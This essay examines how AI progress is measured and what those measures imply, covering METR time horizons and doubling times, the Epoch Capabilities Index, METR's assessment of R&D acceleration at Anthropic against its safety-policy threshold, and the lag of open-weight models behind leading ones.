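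A smaller lead can build up over several releases. In the 20 months after March 2025, the horizon grew from about an hour to 27 hours. That is about 4.8 doublings, which would have taken 33 months at the old rate, so AI is about 13 months ahead of the old trend. This is a change of pace rather than a jump, and the 13-month figure is approximate because the 27 hours come from a newer and harder set of tasks.

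### When the tasks run out

Estimates of the size of a single jump can be imprecise, as the release of Claude Opus 4.6 in early 2026 shows. In January, the longest measured horizon was about five hours, for Claude Opus 4.5. Opus 4.6 came out two and a half months after Opus 4.5, and *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports that its estimated horizon was about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours.

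The next table converts these figures into months ahead of the trend, treating the earlier five hours as exact. The 4.4-month doubling time comes from an estimate of 135 days in Greenblatt (2025), *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*.

| Doubling time of the prior trend | If the horizon was 5.3 hours | If it was 12 hours | If it was 66 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | −1.9 | 6.3 | 23.6 |
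| 4.4 months | −2.1 | 3.1 | 14.0 |
| 3.6 months | −2.2 | 2.0 | 10.9 |

On the seven-month trend, the same release could be two months late or almost two years early. The last row also depends on hindsight, because METR calculated the 3.6 months from later systems.

The interval is so wide because METR was running out of hard tasks. METR (2026) explains that most of its original tasks took people eight hours or less. A system that solves nearly all of them must have a long horizon, but there are too few failures to show how long. Cotra adds that for the longest tasks, METR more often had to guess how long people would need.

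METR therefore had to build longer tasks, as other testers do when systems master a benchmark (a standard set of test problems). A new set extends the series of measurements but makes it less uniform. If the new tasks are harder for AI than old ones of the same length, progress will seem to slow down when testers switch sets, and if they are easier, it will seem to jump. Testers can detect the difference in difficulty by running some systems on both sets. The chess association had a similar problem when it changed its computers.

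### Whether equal multiples are equal progress

Counting doublings assumes that each doubling of the horizon is a similar amount of progress. Nguyen and Fithian tested this by estimating, rather than assuming, how difficulty for AI rises with task length, using METR's 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. Difficulty rose fairly steadily over most of the range but hardly at all between two and 30 minutes. Going from a horizon of three minutes to one of 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although each is a tenfold gain and counts as 23 months of progress at the rate of one doubling every seven months.

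A steadily improving system would have passed through the flat stretch quickly, and its horizon would have appeared to jump. Anyone measuring that jump would have credited the system with months of progress that were an artifact of the scale. Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute that horizons have grown exponentially overall, and the problem matters less for the latest systems, whose horizons are well beyond 30 minutes.

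ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, recalculated the horizons allowing for uncertainty about how long people take on the tasks. A systematic error as large as the differences between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. Multiplying all horizons by the same factor leaves the doubling time unchanged, though an error that affects long tasks more than short ones could change it. ErnestScribbler gives the example of METR using stronger engineers on the harder tasks, but could not test for this effect without more data.

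Horizons are also much longer on tasks built for testing than on ordinary work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares horizons inferred from benchmark scores with those that OpenAI and Google have reported for work inside their own companies. At a success rate of 80%, the inferred horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. A factor of 33 is five doublings, or about 18 months at one doubling every 3.6 months. But Naam finds that OpenAI's horizon for real work has grown much more slowly than the inferred one, so it may take far longer than 18 months to reach the length the benchmarks suggest.

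### An index without a unit

The *Epoch Capabilities Index*, from the research group Epoch AI, combines many benchmarks into one score for each AI model. As Nguyen and Fithian explain, it uses a similar statistical method to METR's but doesn't tie the result to human time. A model's score depends on which benchmarks it does well on and how hard they are, and the same calculation estimates both the scores and the difficulty. Epoch AI can add new benchmarks as old ones become too easy, provided that enough models have been tested on both. However, a point on the index has no meaning outside it.

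The zero is arbitrary, as with chess ratings, but the linear formula still works. The best score had been rising by about 14 points a year since September 2024. On 9 November 2026, the AI company Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic, *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*, 2026). It scored 174, five points above the previous record of 169, held by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. At 14 points a year, that is about 4.3 months of progress.

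Fable 5.2's lead over the earlier trend is 4.3 months minus the time between the two releases. If they were two months apart, Fable 5.2 was 2.3 months early, and if they were more than 4.3 months apart, it was late. Epoch AI's newsletter of 11 November reported that the score beat the earlier trend, but the lead is small compared with the precision of the scores. One point equals about 26 days of progress at the earlier rate, so rounding both scores to whole numbers can change the lead by up to about 26 days.

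Another way to measure the lead is to time how long a competitor takes to catch up, as Sempere did with the *Great Eastern*. Epoch AI reported on 17 November that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had roughly tied with Fable 5.2, so the lead lasted little more than a week. The two models were then at the top of the index, but neither met Epoch AI's standard for an employee when Hong (2026) tried them on tasks from the group's own work in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*

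Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no existing measure of AI has points that always represent the same amount of improvement. A higher score probably means a better model, but five points at the top of a scale may represent a bigger or smaller improvement than five points in the middle. If Epoch AI stretched its scale so that each point above 169 became two, Fable 5.2 would score 179 and its jump would equal 8.6 months instead of 4.3, even though the models' answers had not changed.

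The trend's straightness is some evidence for the existing scale, because a badly uneven scale should produce a crooked line. But dprkay (2026) suggests in *dprkay's Shortform*, a series of posts on the forum LessWrong, that the index may be biased towards straight lines. Researchers write new benchmarks in response to what models can do, and companies train models with the benchmarks in mind.

### Twice as fast as before

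Much of the recent debate is about the pace of progress rather than single jumps. In 2026 METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, studying how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that the company was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders mainly have one series to examine, AECI, which is Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index.

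According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR found that AECI scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, and summed this up as roughly two years of past progress in one year. One of those two years would have happened anyway, so only the rest is a lead over the old trend. The table gives that lead after a year for each of METR's estimates:

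| METR's estimate | Speed-up | Lead after one year |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest across different ways of analysing the data | 1.1 | 1 month |
| With models from all developers | 1.4 | 5 months |
| Lower end of the 95% interval | 1.5 | 6 months |
| Main estimate | 1.9 | 11 months |
| Upper end of the 95% interval | 2.8 | 22 months |
| Highest across different ways of analysing the data | 2.9 | 23 months |

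At 1.9 times the old pace, Anthropic would need eleven years to get ten years ahead. A ten-year threshold would therefore miss an acceleration that METR considers important for safety.

METR offers two explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its later progress, or its models may be less closely tuned to benchmarks than competitors' are.

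Part of the lead may also be a jump. Anthropic introduced Mythos, a more powerful line of models, in 2026. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) grants that the data on public models alone could fit a single jump at Mythos with no change of pace. In Mowshowitz's view, the unreleased models in METR's data rule this out, and adding them raises the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 to 1.9. dprkay redrew METR's graph with both a jump at Mythos and a steeper line afterwards. This version also fits the data well, and its new pace is 1.63 times the old one.

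The two accounts predict different rates of future progress, 1.63 or 1.9 times the old pace. The series is still too short to distinguish between them. dprkay acknowledges that the whole pattern may be noise, since the error bars are very large.

The date assigned to each model also matters. Companies use new models internally before they sell them, so release dates come later than the capability. A constant delay doesn't change the slope of a trend, because it moves every point by the same amount. But public progress will look slower than actual progress if companies start to hold models back for longer, and faster if they start to release them sooner.

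Some of the unreleased models in METR's graph have the same dates as public ones, and dprkay takes them to be different versions of the same models. The versions differ by 1.6 to 1.7 points, which is about three weeks of progress at the recent pace of 29 points a year, or nearly six weeks at the earlier pace of roughly 15 points a year.

### The choice of baseline

"Twice as fast" is easy to misunderstand because sources use different baselines. METR's baseline is the 19 months up to October 2025. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) describes Anthropic as working around twice as quickly as a year earlier. By METR's dating, the faster period had already begun by then. Cotra's *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) compares the latest year with the twelve months before it. These baselines give the same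 answer only if progress was steady throughout.

Time horizons suggest that the earlier rate of progress wasn't constant. Greenblatt estimated in August 2025 that time horizons had doubled about every 210 days over the long run, every 185 days in 2024 and every 135 days up to that point in 2025. The latest doubling time is 3.6 months, or about 110 days, which makes progress 1.9 times as fast as the long-run rate, 1.7 times as fast as in 2024 and 1.2 times as fast as in that part of 2025. The exact ratios are uncertain because the task sets differ, but the size of the speedup depends heavily on the baseline.

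Anthropic's safety policy contains a threshold for accelerated research. In Cotra's paraphrase of the version in force since July 2026, Anthropic meets the threshold if it observes or expects overall progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to AI research, and if the automation of research could plausibly be the cause. The threshold is a ratio of rates, not a number of years, so the lead it implies depends on how long the faster pace lasts.

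Anthropic's baseline is "the fastest sustained rate", which should be at least as high as METR's average over 19 months, so the same progress gives an equal or lower ratio. Someone also has to decide when AI began to contribute much. If it was early 2025, the fast progress later that year is part of the acceleration, but if it was late 2025, that progress raises the baseline.

A small difference in the estimate can then determine whether the company has reached the threshold. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that Anthropic said in the public version of a report in August that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR calculated from figures in the private version that one indicator implied a factor of 1.97. Over a year, the difference between 1.97 and 2 is about eleven days of progress at the old rate, far less than anyone can measure.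 In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR considers it plausible that the company's models of mid-July had already crossed the threshold. Anthropic announced in a securities filing on 10 November that it had met the threshold. It based this decision on its overall rate of progress and the models it expected to build, not on what it had observed from current models.

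*Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025), a survey, asked forecasters about a more than threefold increase in the rate of progress. It described this as the improvements of the past three years, from before ChatGPT to GPT-5, happening every year. Naming the years removed part of the ambiguity and let respondents picture the amount of progress without knowing any index, but the description doesn't specify which improvements count.

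Short records make every choice of baseline less certain. Epoch AI looked for acceleration in four measures of AI and found it in three. The fourth, a benchmark called WeirdML V2, had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before they answer. With so little earlier data, the test could easily have missed a change. The other three mostly cover programming and mathematics, where computers can check answers automatically and companies have trained their models hardest, so progress in other work may not have accelerated.

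### How far open-weight models are behind

Developers of open-weight models publish the trained model, so anyone can download and run it. Analysts often state in months how far these models lag behind the best ones. Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that the best open-weight models lagged by an average of about three months on its index.

This is Sicherl's time distance, counted from the date when any model first reached the best open-weight model's score. Both dates are on record, so calculating it doesn't require extrapolating a trend.

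The result also avoids the problem that Lewis describes. Stretching the top of Epoch AI's scale would change both models' scores but not the dates on which the models reached the same level. The same is true of any change to the scale that keeps the models in the same order, so a lag in months can be meaningful even where the size of a jump depends on an arbitrary scale. The choice of benchmarks still matters, because a different set could put the models in a different order.

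A constant lag in months can hide a growing gap in capability. When the best models gain 14 points a year, a three-month lag equals 3.5 points, and if the pace doubles, it equals seven. A company that wants to know how long its advantage lasts needs the lag in months, while someone comparing what two models can do today needs the gap in points or, better still, the models' results on particular tasks.

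Release dates also affect this measure, because the comparison uses the best models that companies have made public. If a company has had a better model for four months without releasing it, an open-weight model that is three months behind the best public model may be seven months or more behind the unreleased one.
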